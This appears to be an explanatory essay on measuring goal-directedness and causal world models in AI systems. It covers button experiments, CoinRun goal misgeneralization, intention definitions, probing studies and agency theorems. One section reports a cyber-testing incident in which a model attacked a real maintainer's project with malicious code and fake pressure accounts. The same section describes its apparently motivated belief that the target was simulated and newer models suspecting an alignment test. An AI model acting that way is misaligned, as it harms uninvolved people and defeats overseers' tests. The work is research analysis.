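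Suppose a language model plays the mouse, is told in the prompt that the cheese is now mostly on the left, and heads left. Kenton and colleagues don't discuss prompts, so any verdict has to be inferred from their definitions, which seem to permit two, as they did for the mouse that could see the cheese. If the prompt is drawn as an ordinary observation, the weights fix the rule from prompts to moves, and nothing has adapted. If the prompt is instead drawn as the means of informing the model of a changed mechanism, the model's policy has changed from right to left.

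There is a good case for the second drawing. An experimenter can inform people of a change by telling them, and it would be odd to accept that method for people but not for language models. *Robust agents learn causal world models* also counts a policy as adaptive if it takes a description of the change as an input and then acts well without retraining.

But the second drawing counts too many systems as agents. A thermostat with a "heater"/"cooler" switch that reverses its rule also "adapts" if the experimenter flips the switch whenever the equipment changes. That switch can convey only one change, whereas a prompt can describe wiring, ice or prices that nobody mentioned in training. So it seems more useful to test which descriptions a system handles correctly than to argue about how to draw the prompt.

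### Two buttons and four descriptions

A small experiment could do this. The prompt describes two machines, A and B, and two buttons with the same letters. It asks the model to earn as much as it can with a single press. There are four basic descriptions:

1. Machine A pays £10 and machine B pays nothing. Each button works its own machine.
2. Machine B pays £10 and machine A pays nothing. Each button works its own machine.
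3. Machine A pays, but the wiring is swapped, so each button works the other machine.
4. Machine A pays, but neither button is connected to anything.

A model that responds to consequences presses A, then B, then B for the first three descriptions. The experimenter can't learn anything from its answer to the fourth alone, because both presses are equally useless. The experimenter therefore runs the third and fourth descriptions again with machine B paying, and starts a fresh session each time so the model can't learn from earlier answers.

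| Wiring | Machine that pays | Responds to consequences | Responds to the name of the paying machine | Always presses A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | A | A | A | A |
| Normal | B | B | B | A |
| Swapped | A | B | A | A |
| Swapped | B | A | B | A |
| Disconnected | A | No effect of which machine pays | A | A |
| Disconnected | B | No effect of which machine pays | B | A |

The first two rows can't distinguish a model that wants the money from one that repeats the letter next to "£10", but the swapped wiring can. The disconnected buttons serve the same purpose as the mouse's conveyor belt. A response to the payment should vanish once presses have no effect.

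Real models give mixed results, so the experimenter needs to measure how often the model follows the consequences and how often it follows the name. Let S be how often the model presses A when machine A pays, minus how often it presses A when machine B pays. Suppose the model follows the consequences in a share c of runs, follows the name in a share w, and otherwise ignores which machine pays. Then S should be c + w with normal wiring, w − c with swapped wiring, and w with the buttons disconnected. For example, if the model with normal wiring presses A in 90 per cent of runs when machine A pays and 10 per cent when machine B pays, S is 0.8. If those figures are 20 and 80 per cent with swapped wiring, S is −0.6. Then c is 0.7 and w is 0.1, so S should be 0.1 with the buttons disconnected, which the experimenter can check. Telling 0.1 from zero takes about 400 runs of each prompt.

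A model could still pass by using a trick, such as choosing the other letter whenever the word "swapped" appears. New wordings can expose this trick, which gives the wrong answer if someone swapped the wires on Monday and swapped them back on Tuesday. No finite list of prompts excludes every such trick, but each new prompt lengthens the table of tricks needed to explain the model's answers, while the explanation in terms of earning money stays the same length.

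The experimenter can also describe normal wiring in the prompt but swap the real wires. A model that relies on the description will press the wrong button at first. Checking whether it switches buttons after several presses without a reward tests learning from experience, which is a separate question.

### Moving the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a well-known experiment of this general kind. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. The researchers then put the coin elsewhere without retraining the networks. The characters still avoided the obstacles, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

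This shows that the coin's location did not guide the networks, though something else may have. Their behaviour is consistent with "reach the end of the level", "keep going right", or a large stock of reflexes for dealing with obstacles. A level in which the route to the end runs left would distinguish the first explanation from the second.

Because the coin was visible on the screen, moving it showed which features a fixed policy used, so this was not a full adaptation test either. Langosco and colleagues came closer to one when they changed the training by putting the coin in a random place in a few per cent of levels. Even this small change made the networks noticeably better at going to the coin, as one would expect if the training process is the agent. Later in 2022, Shah and colleagues described similar failures in other systems, including a language model that produced needless questions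 before doing simple sums because every worked example in its prompt had contained a question.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

Another intervention guarantees the outcome even if the agent doesn't take the action. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses this intervention to define intention. An agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent.

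One example is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it, even though he knew the fire would do so. The definition also covers intermediate steps. A robot that resists being switched off while fetching coffee intends to stay on, because it would have no reason to resist if the coffee were certain to arrive without it.

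People often act for several reasons at once, and the simple definition misses them all. Suppose Alice gives to charity because it helps people, impresses her friends and reduces her tax. Each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, so giving is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If she were guaranteed one benefit without giving, keeping the money would be worth only 4, but with two guaranteed it would be worth 8. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of outcomes whose guarantee would make the alternative at least as good. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a set, so Alice intends all of them. The newsletter the charity sends her belongs to none, because removing it from a set never changes whether the alternative is as good.

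The cleanest version of the button experiment adds a small cost. Suppose button A earns £10 and costs £1 to press, while button B is free and earns nothing. A model that wants money presses A. The experimenter then guarantees £10 for pressing B as well. A model that pressed A for the money should switch to B, which now leaves it with £10 instead of £9. A model that is merely biased towards the letter A will keep pressing A.

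Ward and colleagues prove that their definition, which refers to the agent's own beliefs, agrees with a purely behavioural one if the agent is robustly optimal and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. They apply the behavioural version to reinforcement-learning agents and language models. The condition matters because the behavioural test can fail when the agent's beliefs are wrong. A model that doesn't believe the guarantee will keep pressing A, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that it wasn't after the money.

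### Telling a model that its target is real

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

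The model had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reported an experiment to test whether it would have stopped if it had known that they were real. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary, and the model carries on from there. The researchers applied up to 16 edits to the summary from just before the attack, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. In some runs they let the model continue, with a simulator generating the replies to its commands so that nothing reached the outside world. In others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

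About four edits, on average, were enough to make Mythos 5 answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But even with all 16 edits, it continued attacking in every sample. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

That last figure is alarming for safety, but the other 22 samples are just as informative for the causal test. They show that the model could respond to something in the summary, because a system that had stopped reading, or that was bound to finish whatever it had begun, would have attacked in all 25. Mythos 5 responded much more to a prohibition than to information about who would suffer.

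The model's insensitivity to whether the target was real or simulated suggests that the harm was a side effect, like the destruction of Alice's car. If the model had wanted to hurt someone, it should have had a reason to attack only when told that the target was real. The model may still have had the goal of retrieving the data, because the experiment varied who would be harmed, not whether the attack would help to retrieve it. To test for that goal, an experimenter could give the model the data by another route, or establish that the maintainer's project had no connection to the network, and see whether the attack stopped.

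Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 other simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. When it didn't, the reasons it wrote down were mostly practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, whereas Claude Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. This is some indirect evidence that Mythos 5 was sensitive to whether an attack would work, but a model's stated reasons are weaker evidence than an experiment that removes the obstacles.

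Alternatively, the edits may never have changed what the model assumed while working. During attacks it often reasoned that the maintainer was simulated, sometimes because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the clearly invalid arguments all favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would permit the attack, and they suspect motivated reasoning. If they are right, the causal test has a problem that did not arise with the mouse. The test assumes that the experimenter can inform the system of a change and then watch what it does. This assumption fails if the system changes its beliefs to suit its current plan, and the experimenter may be unable to tell whether the system is ignoring a consequence or has persuaded itself that the consequence isn't real.

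Newer Anthropic models attacked much less, but they also more often classified the scenario as a possible test of their alignment. This may explain the drop in attacks.

### What a network must know in order to adapt

These experiments all involve only a few changes. Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem shows that if a system copes with a very wide range of changes, its policies almost always reveal a causal model of whatever affects its utility.

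The proof works by finding the point at which the system switches from one decision to another. Suppose there is no ice, so the mouse always arrives where it heads, and an observer doesn't know how often the cheese is on the right. The experimenter announces that with probability r she will put the cheese on the left, and will otherwise leave it where it falls. If it naturally falls on the right with probability q, it now ends up there with probability (1 − r)q. A perfect cheese-seeker heads right until this drops below one half. If the mouse switches at r = 0.44, then q must be 0.5/0.56, or about 0.9, so the observer learns where the cheese usually is without looking at it. By combining many interventions, Richens and Everitt recover the causal links as well as the probabilities, including links among variables that the agent can't observe.

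The system needn't be perfect. Suppose the mouse can make choices that lower its chance of success by up to 5 percentage points. It could then switch anywhere between r = 0.42 and r = 0.47, so the observer can conclude only that q is between about 0.86 and 0.95. Richens and Everitt prove that when this shortfall, called regret, is small, the error grows in proportion to it. Weak causal links may disappear from the recovered model.

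The agent may know which change has occurred, but it must still cope with all of them. The proof also excludes tasks in which the agent's action affects its utility by changing the environment. That rules out the original mouse on ice, whose move affects where it ends up, and most of what a robot does. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks but don't prove it.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal with actions that do change the environment. They vary the agent's goals instead of its surroundings. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences, and the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If an action leads from one state to another with probability P, an observer can estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

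√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The test gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two ways. For example, a mouse on ice might succeed either by arriving where it headed on at most k of 100 attempts or by doing so on more than k, and it must signal its choice with its first move. If its choice changes when k reaches 75, it arrives where it heads about three times in four. When the true probability is P = 0.75 and the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.1), the error in this estimate is at most 0.22 for goals of 10 steps, 0.06 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must have an accurate model if it can do so over long enough sequences.

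Richens and colleagues describe their method as the missing third of a set. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse planning derives a goal from a policy and a model, and their method derives a model from a policy and a goal. It assumes that the environment is finite, that its rules never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the agent sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the last assumption.

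The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.01, it allows an error of 0.015 for 101 steps, which is larger than P, so the agent might not know that the event can happen. There is no guarantee for short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that depend only on the next state even though its choices put no useful limits on the probabilities. If a model passes the button test, its choice shows which press is better, but not how likely either press is to succeed.

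People use the phrase "world model" for many different things, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. In these theorems it means only that an observer could calculate the environment's probabilities from the policy. The network need not contain anything that looks like a map, and an enormous table of correct responses would qualify. The 2024 theorem also covers only what affects the agent's utility. If harm to a stranger plays no part in a system's goal, the system can adapt perfectly to everything that matters to that goal and still attack at the same rate whether or not the stranger is real.

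## Measuring goal-directedness in language models

If a language model presses the wrong button in a task with a money reward, it may not be pursuing the money, or it may have misunderstood how the buttons are wired. The error looks the same in both cases, so measuring how strongly a model pursues a goal requires first measuring what the model can do.

### Having an ability and using it

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities to achieve a goal in its prompt:

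GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance)

Nobody can directly observe performance "with full use of capabilities", so Everitt and colleagues estimate it. They split a task into subtasks, test the model on each one alone, and simulate how well a system with those abilities would do if it used them all.

In the simplest task, a model has to build the tallest two-block tower it can. It isn't given the blocks' heights, but it can measure any block any number of times. Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. In a separate subtask, the model only has to estimate the height of one block, and the experimenters record its errors. The simulation adds errors from this record to the true heights, picks the two blocks with the largest resulting estimates, and calculates that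 tower's true height. It repeats this 10,000 times.

Suppose there are three blocks, of 10, 8 and 7 cm. The tallest two-block tower is 18 cm, and a random pair averages 16.67 cm. When the model only has to estimate one block's height, it averages four readings. If it did this for each block in the full task, it would seldom confuse the two shorter blocks, and its towers would average 17.97 cm. Instead, it reads each block only once and leaves out the wrong block in nearly 18 per cent of attempts. Its towers average 17.82 cm, so its score is (17.82 − 16.67)/(17.97 − 16.67), or 0.88.

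Suppose a second model reads each block only once in both the full task and the subtask. Its towers also average 17.82 cm, but this is the most its measured ability allows, so it scores 1. The measure assumes that models use their abilities more fully on short subtasks than on long tasks, so a model that underuses them equally in both still gets a full score. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and argue that their results support it.

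*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* suggests that accounting for capability might handle cases like the mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it moves. That mouse achieves no more by using its full capabilities than by moving at random, so the formula gives 0/0, which at least avoids a misleading score.

### Eight models and a few blocks

Everitt and colleagues used four main tasks:

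| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing the possible divisions, evaluating them, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, and also build the towers | The same three, plus building towers to order |
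| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All of the above |

In tasks that involved building two towers, the environment replaced one action in five with a random one, and one status update in five came with an irrelevant Wikipedia passage.

The evaluation tested eight models in March and April 2025: three versions of Gemini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All are now long out of date, so their scores are useful mainly for what they show about the method. Each model attempted every task and subtask with 30 random seeds, using three, four and five blocks. The evaluation left out reasoning models because those available at the time often made up the environment's replies.

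Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall may have been due to chance. The clearest sign was that every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then built unequal towers.

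Longer conversations can make models perform worse, which might explain the gap. To test this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation at least as long as the full task. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, except Gemini 1.5 Flash in some conditions, so conversation length explains at most part of the gap.

Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it didn't do as well as its measuring ability allowed. The models' ranking was similar across the four tasks and in another task where a 15-block tower kept falling down and the model could either rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model, though all the evidence comes from stacking blocks.

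### Unwilling or unable to combine

A model might also fall short because combining abilities is itself an ability. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), a later study of a different kind of system, supports this explanation. It compared 17 fast systems, which choose from a list of actions without first writing out any reasoning, with a reasoning model, GPT-6.1. For each situation, drawn from household simulations, customer service, web browsing or coding, a system chose the next action and separately answered factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked.

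GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 88 per cent of 19,663 situations. In 85 per cent of those it got wrong, it had answered every factual question correctly. In some situations, the facts covered by the questions were enough to determine the right action. Some systems could identify all these facts and chose perfectly when given only the facts, but their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points when they had to identify the facts and choose an action at once. An ordinary program that combined the systems' own factual answers chose correctly at least 96 per cent of the time.

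This gap resembles the one between subtasks and full tasks in block building, but lack of effort is an odd explanation for a system that answers in one pass and can't decide to work longer. Li and colleagues say their results don't identify what the systems compute internally. Difficulty combining abilities would explain a badly chosen tower better than it explains the missing measurements, since Gemini 1.5 Pro had identified the need for more readings and could have taken them.

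Those missing readings could also reflect a competing goal, since developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish promptly. Everitt and colleagues measure only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt. *Technical Report* (2025) instead examined whether models keep the goal in their instructions through interactions of up to about 140,000 tokens (word fragments). The longer a model had spent on a different goal, the further its stated goal drifted from the original, and its statements generally matched its behaviour. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another, whereas most models either kept exploiting one solution or performed surprisingly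 badly.

### A useless key

Researchers can also try to find out how a model represents its situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues, does this for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights. The model saw a whole grid as text, including the walls, its position and the goal, and chose one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floor to mazes without loops. The model made ten attempts at each of 300 grids.

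On the smallest grids, 97 per cent of the model's moves were on a shortest path, compared with 79 per cent on the largest. Accuracy was 100 per cent on open floor and 67 per cent in the mazes. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This is evidence against the model relying on a habit such as preferring to go right, which would help on one version of a grid and hurt on its mirror image. It doesn't rule out simple rules that work equally well on a rotated grid, such as "step towards the goal unless a wall is in the way".

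Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every attempt. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts. About 3 per cent of all moves were not on a shortest path, and 75 per cent of those went towards the key, or roughly two moves in a hundred overall. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key. The model collected it 67 per cent of the time.

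Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The instructions may also have contributed, because they explained how to use keys and doors even when the grid had no door. Either way, a single goal doesn't fully explain the behaviour. To test whether the model was pursuing the key or just responding to the letter K, an experimenter could change what picking up the key does, as in the button experiment.

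### Reading the model's map

A network's activations are the numbers that its layers compute as it processes a text. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from them. Arghal and colleagues recorded activations just before the model began to reason about a move and just after it finished. They trained a probe to tell, from these activations and a square's coordinates, whether the square was the model's position, the goal, a wall or open floor.

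Before the model began reasoning, the probe was right for about 70 per cent of squares, and for 76 per cent on 11-by-11 grids. A simpler linear probe was right for only 39 per cent on those grids, so the information is not easily readable. The probe found the goal square 83 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on grid size, but it also marked neighbouring squares as the goal. When restricted to a single square for the model or the goal, it was on average less than two steps off, even on the largest grids, but it often missed walls.

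Other probes looked for the distance to the goal and for the moves the model was about to make.

| What the probe reads | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What is in each square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Distance to the goal | Off by 3.2 steps on average | Off by 2.7 steps on average |
| The next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| The next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | Lower |

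Reasoning seems to make the map harder to read and the next move easier to read, as one would expect if the model uses the map to work out a move and then no longer needs it. The evidence for longer plans is weaker. Moves through a grid are not random, so the 0.1 per cent chance of guessing five moves at random is too low a baseline. Suppose each move repeats the previous one 60 per cent of the time. A probe that read the first move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time, and simply predicted that the model would keep going in the same direction, would get all five right 0.415 × 0.6⁴, or about 5 per cent, of the time.

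### Does the model use the map?

A probe can find information in a network that has no effect on the network's choices. Similarly, a thermometer beside a boiler contains information about the boiler's temperature, but that information may not affect the boiler.

Arghal and colleagues first checked whether the model's moves were correct on the decoded maps. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the decoded one. They take this to suggest that many errors come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But some mistakes will be correct on an inaccurate map by chance. On open floor, two of the four moves often bring the model closer to the goal, so a misplaced goal on the map can easily make a wrong move count as right. In the mazes, where usually only one move is best, the figure was 37 per cent, not far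 above the 25 per cent expected if the best move were picked at random.

Averaged over grid sizes, 86.9 per cent of the moves were correct on the real grid and 82.5 per cent on the decoded map. Moves that suited only the real grid therefore outnumbered moves that suited only the map. We would expect the reverse if the map accurately recorded the model's beliefs. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred map to one position for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did, but extra candidates also make it easier for any move to count as correct.

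An intervention gives more direct evidence. Arghal and colleagues took pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the model or the goal and required different moves. They copied activations from one run into the other to see whether the model's move would change. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once did, but only at the part of the text that described the grid or at the token just before the answer. Copying at the grid description is close to showing the model a different grid, and copying at the last token is close to giving it a different answer. Neither result shows that the model relies on the map that the probe found between those two positions.

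The probes show that GPT-OSS-20B contains information about position, goal and distance. The model must use some such information to find its way, but the experiments don't show that it uses the copy the probes detected.

The method also needs a task that the model can do. In grids partly hidden by fog, GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model at the time, also went to known dead ends and retraced its steps needlessly. Arghal and colleagues left these grids out of the main study because they could not tell whether the models lacked ability or goal-directedness.

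### Classifying policies by their origin

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid specifying a goal at all. They ask whether a policy looks more like one that someone produced by optimising for a randomly chosen reward, or like one that someone picked at random. Their score is the ratio

G(policy) = P(policy | optimised for a random reward) / P(policy | picked at random)

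Suppose a mouse lives on two squares and can stay or move at each step, so it has four deterministic policies. If each square has a random reward, the best policy is always to go to the better square and stay there. Two policies do this, one for each square, and each is best half the time. Picking policies at random would produce each one a quarter of the time, so "go left and stay there" scores 0.5/0.25, or 2. "Always move" and "always stay" score 0 because neither is ever best.

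Larger environments have too many policies for this calculation, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of examples from the two sources. If it gives a probability p that a policy came from optimisation, the score is p/(1 − p). For "go left and stay there", a perfect classifier would give 2/3, so the score would be (2/3)/(1/3) = 2. Another version compares policies optimised for sparse rewards, which are close to zero in most states, with policies optimised for dense rewards, which vary everywhere. The idea is that a sparse reward requires planning further ahead.

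In 10,000 small random environments, the classifier's most useful clue was how often a policy stayed where it was, since policies that did so in many states were more likely to be random. This is a reasonable sign of whether a policy was optimised, but it also gives the classifier a shortcut. Xu and Rivera found evidence of this in Taxi, a simple game about collecting and delivering a passenger. They altered 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops. This should have made the policies look less goal-directed, but their ratings barely changed. Xu and Rivera concluded that the classifier was probably responding to how often the taxi stayed put.

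Xu and Rivera extended the method to the language model Llama-2-7B by fine-tuning copies of it on worked mathematics problems. Some copies received feedback on every token, and others on only one or ten tokens per example. A classifier trained on the activations of copies fine-tuned on one set of problems could correctly rank copies fine-tuned on another set by how much feedback they had received. The amount of feedback therefore leaves a detectable trace, but this doesn't establish that the trace is a goal, because all the copies were learning to predict the same kind of text. The classifier might be detecting how much the training had changed the model, and Xu and Rivera warn that it may have picked up peculiarities of the fine-tuning process.

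*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* objects more broadly that two systems can pursue the same goal by quite different internal means, so they may share no common trace of it. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not tell from the weights which task a network had learned. Xu and Rivera used activations from copies of a single model, so this result is only limited evidence against them. It still gives a reason to doubt that a classifier trained on one model would work on another.

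### What behaviour leaves open

Even an observer who knows a system's goal may be unable to predict what the system will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much the observer can predict. They assume that the system chooses whatever it believes will best achieve its goal, and that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are accurate in the environment where it was observed.

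In their example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B. Forty per cent of patients have a blood pressure reading that I will call normal.

Treatment B cures all of these patients and treatment A cures half. The system is then deployed among patients who take a second drug, which gives everyone a normal reading.

The earlier data show how well the treatments work for the 40 per cent of patients whose readings were already normal, but not for the other 60 per cent after the drug has changed their readings. B could cure from 40 to 100 per cent of all patients, and A from 20 to 80 per cent. A system that believes B will cure 80 per cent and A 20 per cent will choose B, while one that believes B will cure 40 per cent and A 80 per cent will choose A. Both systems would have behaved identically before, so the observer can't predict which treatment the system will choose.

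The range of possible differences between B and A shows how much the observer knows. If the whole range were above zero, the system would certainly choose B.

| What the observer can assume | Lowest value of B minus A | Highest value of B minus A |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is known and the system's earlier beliefs were accurate | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| Those beliefs may have been off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | 0.88 |
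| The system pursues a proxy that is met in at least 90% of cures | −0.64 | 0.82 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, but nobody knows what | −1 | 1 |

More relevant experience narrows the range. If a share q of the original patients had normal readings, B would cure at least q of the new patients and A at most 0.5q + (1 − q), so B is certain to seem better once q exceeds two thirds. Observing the system in several environments also narrows the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can't tell from behaviour, however long they watch, whether a system believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group.

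### Agent or mechanism

Examining a system's internals could help when behavioural evidence is insufficient. If an observer could use a probe to read the medical system's estimate of treatment A's effect on patients taking the second drug, and an intervention showed that the system relied on that estimate, the observer could predict its choice.

Internal evidence can also distinguish systems that behave identically. Suppose one program navigates grids by searching for the shortest path, and another looks up each move in a table. If both always move correctly, no score based on their moves can tell them apart. A probe might find distances and partial routes in the first program's memory but only moves in the second's. That would show which program plans, but not which is an agent, since Orseau and colleagues count AlphaGo's policy network as an agent even though it only reacts to the board.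 The grid probes also don't establish a belief interpretation, because nobody checked whether updates to the decoded beliefs follow Bayes' rule.

Most of these measures assume that the system has a goal. The block-building score starts from the goal in the prompt, and a short program that measures each block ten times and stacks the two tallest would score 1. Bellot and colleagues assume that the system is maximising something. Xu and Rivera include an alternative without a goal, but only a random policy, which they describe as a rough substitute for the devices in the agent-device test. A marble on a tilted floor that always rolls to the left-hand square and stays there gets the same score of 2 as a mouse that prefers that square. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to move whatever the mouse likes to the other side and leave the floor as it is.
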